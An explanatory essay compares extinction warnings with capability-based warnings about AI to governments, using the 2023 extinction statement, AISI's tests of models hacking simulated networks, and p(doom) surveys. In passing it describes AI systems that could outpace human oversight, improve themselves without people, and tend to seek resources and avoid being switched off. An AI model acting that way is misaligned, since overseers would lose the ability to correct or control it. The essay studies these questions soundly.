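# Extinction warnings and capability-based warnings about AI: how each works on governments

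## Two ways of warning a government about AI

Experts who warn governments about artificial intelligence (AI) usually take one of two approaches. Some use an *extinction framing*, describing AI risk mainly as a chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Others use a *capability-based framing*, describing the risk through what testers have measured named systems doing and stating how uncertain those measurements are. Politicians and officials hear both, and a warning that gets a minister's time may still not win the minister's trust or lead to a decision.

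On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence extinction warning. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, reproduced in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.

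The other sentence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI told several OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run", AISI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

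### Severity, time and precision

These sentences differ in severity, time and precision, which people often confuse with one another. Severity is how bad the outcome would be. In the 2023 statement it is human extinction, and in AISI's test it is an intruder controlling a company's research systems. Time is when the dangerous system exists. AISI tested models that OpenAI had already built, whereas extinction warnings usually concern *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Precision is how much of the claim another person could check.

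The 2023 statement is less precise than AISI's report. Its signatories gave no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand and someone who thinks it is one in two could both sign. AISI reported a test result, with conditions and counts. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that ran to completion.

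If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.78¹² is roughly 0.05. The result also applies only to the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error let them start from a better position inside the network than the testers had intended.

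A stated probability falls between a bare claim and a tested result. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called their *p(doom)*. It lets a listener compare one speaker with another, but it is still a judgement. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people on all sides of the AI debate have criticised the term as subjective, alarmist and unscientific.

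The criticism concerns *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of a hundred things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely, about ten happen. Extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast, so an official cannot compare a p(doom) with outcomes. At best, the official can look at how the same person's earlier forecasts of smaller events turned out and judge how relevant that record is to extinction.

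### Careful warnings of catastrophe and loose claims about the present

A warning of extinction can still be careful. An expert might tell a minister that she puts the chance of extinction this century at 3%, that her range runs from 0.1% to 20%, and that a particular test result would move her towards the top of it. She would be using the extinction framing while being as open about her doubt as any tester. If her other forecasts have come true about as often as she expected, she can also fairly claim to be calibrated.

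Something close to this happened on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs parts of a letter from AISI, the same body that counts runs on simulated networks. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes the passage. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter also raised the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement, and described how far this would go as highly uncertain. The harm is severe, though AISI did not mention extinction in the passages Burnham read, and it lies in the future, so no test can yet measure it.

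Hedges like this are easily lost before they reach readers. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* kept AISI's "could" in its account of the letter but left out "highly uncertain".

Claims about present systems can also be wrong, or at least be criticised as exaggerated. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it treated the model as so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathers the public evidence on this argument. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since safeguards or a lack of interested attackers could explain it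 just as well as a lack of ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives Anthropic limited support. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, but the simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

A claim about the present may also rest on no measurement. At the same committee hearing, Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. He inferred this from the speed and nature of the activity, before investigators had finished their work. He may well have been right, but a listener who takes "already happening" to mean "tested" would have given his inference too much weight.

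Other speakers express likelihood in graded words. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organisations on digital attacks, judged AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. This near-term forecast describes a threat of modest severity, and it is more precise than the 2023 statement even without a number.

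Public debate tends to reduce all of this to "near-term" against "long-term" concerns. Bristow and colleagues describe a caricature in which one camp cares about social harms such as bias and inequality and the other about extinction, and they object to both labels. Bias will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" is the wrong label for it. "Long-term" may also be wrong for AI that people cannot control, which might do significant harm within a decade. The capability-based framing belongs to neither camp. A tester who reports that a model broke into a network may have nothing to say about biased hiring software, and the stereotypical member of the social-harms camp distrusts impressive claims about AI's present or future abilities as hype.

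### Who uses each framing, and why

Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, and some heads of companies that build advanced AI have endorsed the extinction framing. Their best reason is that nobody can measure such a catastrophe before it occurs, so a government that waits for proof will act too late. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that the public gave pandemics little thought before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard in the same way.

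The Center also had a social reason for keeping the statement to one sentence. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a succinct text would overcome this obstacle. Critics suspect companies of other motives. One complaint that Bristow and colleagues collect is that talk of extinction advertises the power of a company's product and draws regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance.

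Government testers and security agencies favour the capability-based framing, and developers use it when they announce a model. The best argument for it is that an official can check the claim and knows what to do about it. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded to the Zero Energy result in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he told organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his caution that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

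However, testers can report only what their tests can capture, and tests become less useful as models improve. AISI acknowledged in April that simulated networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models, and it had to build harder ones. A supporter of the extinction framing would add that the most important harm may never appear on a test network.

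Few speakers use only one framing. In the press release that carried the extinction statement, Hendrycks also listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks for governments to deal with. AISI sent Burnham its letter about losing control of AI within a few days of publishing a result about a network.

### Attention, credibility and action

Whether a warning "works" on a government depends on which of three outcomes counts as success. *Attention* means that officials notice an issue and spend time on it. Evidence of attention is easy to find because speeches, hearings, meetings and bills leave records that researchers can count. Attention was the declared aim in 2023, when the announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* expressed the hope of moving extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public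 without seeming eccentric.

*Credibility* is how far an official relies on what a speaker says, including on later and unrelated claims. It leaves few traces. Signs of trust include asking the same expert for advice again, repeating the expert's findings as fact or giving the expert a drafting job. Citing an old forecast as a reason to ignore a new one is a sign that trust has been lost. A hearing on extinction is not evidence of either. Politicians sometimes invite witnesses in order to attack what they say.

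*Action* means a binding or funded government decision, such as a law in force, a budget for testing or a legal duty on developers. Speeches and introduced bills do not count.

Burnham's appearance on 30 November suggests that he was paying AI a good deal of attention. It was his first before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair Parliament's specialist committees, and two days earlier he had spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. There are also signs that he found AISI credible. He read its words aloud, asked it to publish the letter and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

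There has been less action. Burnham committed to seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he asked AI companies to be transparent, which they may refuse to do. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee is a borderline case because it is a real decision about how ministers organise their work but places no duty on anyone outside government. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, will count as action if Parliament passes it.

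It is also difficult to say which message prompted his speech. Within a few days, he had received the letter, spoken with company heads and had one of his own departments attacked. ITPro traces his remarks to AISI's research on cyber tasks, which found that the length of task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months and, by February, was doubling in under five months.

### The officials who receive the warnings

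The same warning may impress one part of a government and fail with another. Elected politicians make the final decisions, but they answer to voters and divide their time among many subjects. Their staff decide which warnings reach them and in what form. Civil servants turn a concern into options, costs and draft rules. Security agencies employ people who can examine a technical claim themselves, and they often pass it on. For example, the NCSC helped to review the design of Zero Energy before Haigh told British organisations what to make of the result. A bare claim about extinction gives a security analyst little to examine, while a politician may have no use for a table of run counts until someone explains what it means for a hospital.

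Much of the experimental evidence on AI warnings comes from members of the public, often through *survey experiments*, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and compare their answers. There is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to officials. Respondents usually read one text from a stranger and bear no responsibility for what follows, whereas officials hear rival accounts, can ask staff to check them, may deal with the same speaker for years and have to defend their decisions in public. Burnham told the MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet at all, and he credited that minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issues within a few months. An experiment in which people read a single text cannot reproduce months of persuasion by a colleague.

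Officials still treat public opinion as evidence in its own right because politicians need votes, and advocates know this. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety listed the scientists' names and reported a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

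## How the 2023 extinction statement reached governments

In the week after it published its one-sentence warning, the Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that policymakers were paying attention. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had reposted the statement with a comment, and the Center thought the White House's attitude to extinction risk had changed rapidly since March. Sunak was plainly responding to the statement, but the American evidence is weaker because the document the Center cited came out before the statement.

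### A sentence that many people could sign

The statement is 22 words long. DW pointed out that the signatories did not explain how to reduce the risk or who should be responsible. These omissions probably made the statement easier to sign, especially for company heads, because signing did not commit them to stopping anything.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had gone further by publishing an open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop work, did not. All three signed the Center's one-sentence statement two months later. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted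 that no moratorium had taken place by then.

Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said that even people working in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others privately had the same worries. The Center wrote in the preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the risk seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. With a public list of names, worried researchers can see that they are not alone, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

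Hendrycks collected the signatures with this in mind. He described his method in a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He judged how many friends each person would need to see on the list before signing. He began with people who needed none, went on to those who needed two or three, and left those who needed seven until later. This took about a month, and he thought emailing everyone at once would have failed completely. Officials should therefore not treat the more than 350 signatures as independent judgements. Some people signed partly because others had, although they still chose to attach their reputations to the claim.

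Officials who could not assess the claim themselves relied mainly on who had signed. Hinton and Bengio had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the signatories also included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The AI company heads who signed appeared to be speaking against their own commercial interests, though critics disputed this. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

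The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave officials no probability. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Governments already accept that some threats deserve permanent institutions even in years when nothing happens. The analogy is less helpful for deciding what such institutions should do about AI. Nuclear inspectors count warheads and track enriched uranium, but in 2023 governments had not agreed on an equivalent to count for AI.

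The Center published the statement on 30 May, when American and European officials were meeting in Sweden for the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. DW reported that the timing was deliberate and that AI regulation was likely to come up at the meeting.

### What officials had heard before the statement

On 30 March a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about two warnings. He began with the Future of Life Institute's letter, published the day before, and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The White House transcript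 records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre. She called the reporter's account "pretty dramatic" and moved on.

The Center later wrote that she had laughed at the notion of extinction risk, but the transcript supports a milder reading. The reporter had jokingly asked whether she would agree that everyone dying "does not sound good", and she remarked on his delivery. When he asked whether President Biden was worried about AI becoming self-aware, she replied that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". Still, she answered the more moderate warning with a statement about policy and the extreme one with a laugh. We can't tell from a single exchange how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from his delivery.

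Officials' interest grew quickly over the next two months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* describes how teachers' alarm about cheating had widened into concerns about misinformation, copyright and jobs. These concerns brought Altman and other chief executives to the White House in early May. Hinton left Google at the start of that month so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

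Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. According to the rush transcript in *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023), the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal immediately suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and called their loss "my biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs in his reply and did not correct him.

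Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was. Altman then answered, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many different ways. Blumenthal had turned Altman's claim about the survival of humanity into a question about employment, which Congress was used to discussing, and Altman had not corrected him.

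The hearing also shows that Congress was already paying attention to AI two weeks before the Center published its statement. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that it could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman proposed that the government consider licensing and testing models above a certain level of capability.

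Blumenthal later opened another hearing by saying that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. This doesn't show that the statement had changed his mind, because he had used almost the same phrase about AI's advances on 16 May, before the statement was published.

The Center's main evidence about the White House has a similar problem. Its newsletter contrasted Jean-Pierre's laughter with the government's new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federal research, and quoted the plan's call for more research on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. But the plan's official page, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development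 Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), is dated 23 May 2023, a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused that line. The plan also drew on responses to an earlier public request for information. The line may not even show a change of mind since March, because agencies usually take months to prepare such a document, and the drafting may well have overlapped with the briefing at which Jean-Pierre laughed.

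Sunak had also discussed the subject on 24 May, when he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they talked about risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government had already set aside an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose work included AI safety. Hendrycks was probably well into collecting signatures by the time of the meeting, so some of the people in the room may already have signed the statement that Sunak reposted six days later.

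### What Sunak and von der Leyen did with the wording

Sunak reposted the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he acknowledged concerns about "existential risk" and said AI could bring "massive benefits". The next day, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch", following the "pro-innovation" approach to regulation it had announced in March.

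On 12 June Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be 'geographical home of global AI safety'* (2023) reported that he supported this by saying the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about the technology.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement word for word in her annual State of the Union speech on 13 September. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (ANSA, 2023). She also wanted companies to commit voluntarily to the principles of the AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, before it came into force, and governments to work towards minimum global standards (von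 der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*).

Sunak repeated the sentence in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said he did not want to be "alarmist" and that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over AI yet, according to *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'*. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, and WebJosh's *Rishi Sunak Says AI "Could Make It Easier To Build Chemical Weapons"* adds that he warned against rushing to regulate AI before fully understanding it. Landi and Fidler (2023) reported that he also wanted the summit to produce a first international statement on the nature of AI risks, and that he called for a global expert panel.

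The UK held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute was the more lasting result, because it gave the government its own staff and budget for testing models.

Sunak and von der Leyen drew different conclusions from the one-sentence extinction statement. Von der Leyen quoted it while promoting global standards alongside a binding European law, and Sunak quoted it while arguing that legislation could wait for better testing. Because the statement proposed no remedy, both could agree with the scientists and continue with the policies they preferred. If it had demanded a moratorium, each would have had to accept or refuse one.

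The best evidence that the statement influenced governments is that two leaders were still quoting it months later, in words they could not have got from ChatGPT or from Hinton's resignation. There is much less evidence that it influenced their decisions. The British taskforce that grew into the AI Safety Institute already had its funding, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The statement is more likely to have influenced the proposal for an expert panel, which von der Leyen made in the same passage as the quotation, but governments already had the climate panel to copy.

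ChatGPT is more likely than the statement to have started the process. Hawley said as much in May, and the chief executives went to the White House because of worries about products that people were already using. The press secretary was answering questions about the Future of Life Institute's letter within a day. GPT-4 and Hinton's departure made the warnings harder to dismiss as the view of a few eccentrics. All of this happened within about six months, so no one can separate the effects precisely. But the order of events shows that the statement didn't put AI risk on governments' agendas. More plausibly, it gave politicians who were already interested in AI a respectable way to say "extinction" in public. It was safer for a prime minister to use the word after Hinton, Altman and Hassabis had.

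Hendrycks later doubted how much warnings of this kind could achieve. In the 2024 interview he argued that the United States and China would not cooperate on AI without a catastrophe, a convincing near miss or very strong signs that AI systems were trying to destroy people. "Scenarios don't seem to particularly move our institutions," he said, "so it will need to be something actual."

### The charge that the warning served the companies

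Critics attacked the statement within hours. Daniel Jeffries, a writer and futurist, thought that people were signing to improve their own standing: "Looks good. Costs nothing." InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* quoted him along with two specialists from companies that work on responsible AI. Geoff Schaefer of Booz Allen Hamilton called such statements "both accurate and overly alarmist" and complained that they kept people from discussing how short-term and long-term risks depend on each other. Susannah Shattuck of Credo AI objected that the right response to even a tiny risk of disaster was to develop safety measures at the same pace as AI, not to halt development. The statement did not call for a halt, so she was partly objecting to a remedy it had not proposed, and readers tend to assume a remedy when a warning does not include one.

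Other critics saw a commercial motive. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker argued that it distracted regulators from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. Researchers later tested this claim in experiments. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the company heads to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, but wrote in an email to the magazine that most of them meant well.

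Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made the fullest version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), which compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers asked for more research into known harms. He argued that AI executives instead talked about speculative future harms, which made discrimination and deepfakes look small and made the companies seem like the only people able to control the technology. He pointed out that the European Commission had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI in 2021, but its president was quoting the extinction statement by September 2023 and pushing to weaken the AI Act a few months later.

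The companies' conduct gives this argument some support. DW noted that while calling for regulation, Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the AI Act, then partly retracted the threat. A licensing system like the one he proposed to the Senate could also suit large companies that can afford to comply. Hendrycks soon had an industry link too. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he became safety adviser to xAI, the AI company Musk launched in July 2023.

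Kayser-Bril has less evidence that companies planned the strategy. His suggestion that executives probably saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it is a guess about their motives. The timing in Brussels also fits his account poorly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission did not formally propose loosening it until November 2025. Many signatories, such as academics who study pandemics and climate change, had no AI product to advertise, and Meta, which did, had no leader on the list. A company head can also benefit from a warning he believes. An official who suspects a commercial motive still has to decide whether Hinton and Bengio, who had no company to protect, were right.

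Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and also reckless to ignore them. In its newsletter, the Center responded to the complaint that officials had nothing to enact. It argued that different AI risks share solutions, and gave as an example a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group that concentrates on present harms. AI Now wanted developers to be legally liable for damage caused by their systems, and the Center reasoned that such a rule could cover both copyright infringement and help with making chemical weapons. The Center also supported AI Now's demand that people be able to override an AI system's decisions. A legislature could use these proposals, but they were published after the statement made headlines and without its signatures, so a minister who had seen only the statement would not have known about them.

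### From AI safety to AI security

The British government kept the institute it had created in 2023 but changed its purpose, or at least how ministers described it. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. He said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

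Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also cited "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. This was a capability-based argument for an institution whose founder had quoted the extinction statement in the speech announcing it. Neither Kyle's letter nor the press release uses the word "extinction".

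He insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the renaming a significant departure from the original mandate, and Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would "explore all the risks". In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say reported that the announcement came amid controversy over signs that the government was giving less attention to AI safety. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI.

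In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised what it saw as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where it thought the systems' own weaknesses could create new dangers. The critics were right that the government had narrowed the remit on bias, whatever Kyle said about continuity. There is less reason to think the government had given up on severe risks, since weapons and cyber-attacks stayed at the centre of the UK institute's work.

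Kyle also kept part of the 2023 warning in a milder form. Near the end of his letter he wrote that the government must consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that nobody yet knew their full extent. He took this from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment commissioned after Bletchley. Its lead author was Yoshua Bengio, one of the first names on the extinction statement.

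## Where p(doom) figures come from and what officials can do with them

By September 2026, people working on AI at the leading companies were publicly estimating the probability of extinction, which the 2023 statement did not include. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both companies of racing to build systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed him on X and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Senator Ted Cruz was among the politicians who reacted to such figures.

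An official who hears a p(doom) figure needs to know what event it refers to and how the speaker arrived at it. Both differ a great deal, even among people who all say "10%".

### What one person's number refers to

Some news coverage of Hubinger's 10% estimate left out its condition or changed its time frame. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards. A week later, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gave the number without that condition. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly has "within the next decade" in the article, but its summary has "this decade", which would end in 2030 rather than 2036. The same 10% over about four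 years would more than double the yearly risk.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from other researchers, who made different assumptions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

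Williams's number is partly a claim about policy. Suppose a minister accepts that the risk is 70% without effective regulation, thinks there is an even chance of getting such regulation, and guesses that it would reduce the risk to 10%. The minister's overall estimate is then 40%. But the 60-point difference between the risk with and without regulation is more useful than the overall estimate, because it measures what regulation would achieve. Few people who state a p(doom) give both of those risks.

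Elon Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Hinton's own figures have varied. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page promoting a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, quotes him as putting the risk at "more than 50 percent" in 2024. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton's two figures are compatible if he expects most of the danger to come after the next decade, but an official would have to ask him whether he does.

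Some well-known p(doom) figures are not estimates of extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really really badly" (Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*). Other warnings include no number. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One listener could take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%.

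Estimates across the field range from about zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses a survey of AI experts to try to explain this gap. Those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

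Interviews with company staff are also a poor guide to how common a view is. The non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called ridiculously high. Palisade acknowledged that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams were over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

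### What researchers answered in surveys

To get a wider sample, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts emailed surveys to people who had published at the main AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected answers from 2,778 researchers but put most questions to only some of them. Respondents to the general question on doom estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness.

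The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median (the middle answer) of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* mistakenly called the 5% a mean, about a third of the actual figure.

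AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

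The median doubled, but opinion changed less than that suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a modest share of respondents makes that same change.

Wording also affects the results. AI Impacts put different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups, a method that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in its *FAQ*. In 2023, a version that named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause had a median of 10%, twice the median for the general question. This is logically odd, because disasters from loss of control are a subset of disasters from AI advances, so they cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question left the median at 5%, so respondents either expected any catastrophe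 to happen within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

The same researchers' estimates of dates depended just as much on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by each of several fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

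Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking for the probability of extinction steers people towards extreme outcomes. A British team instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which was not among the top ten concerns.

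The 3% and the 10% are compatible because the two teams asked about different things. People can think a risk is fairly likely and still worry more about something else. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same order of worries when they rated a list. In the 2024 answers, 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A politician who hears only that "AI researchers fear extinction", or only that "3% do", misses most of what researchers think.

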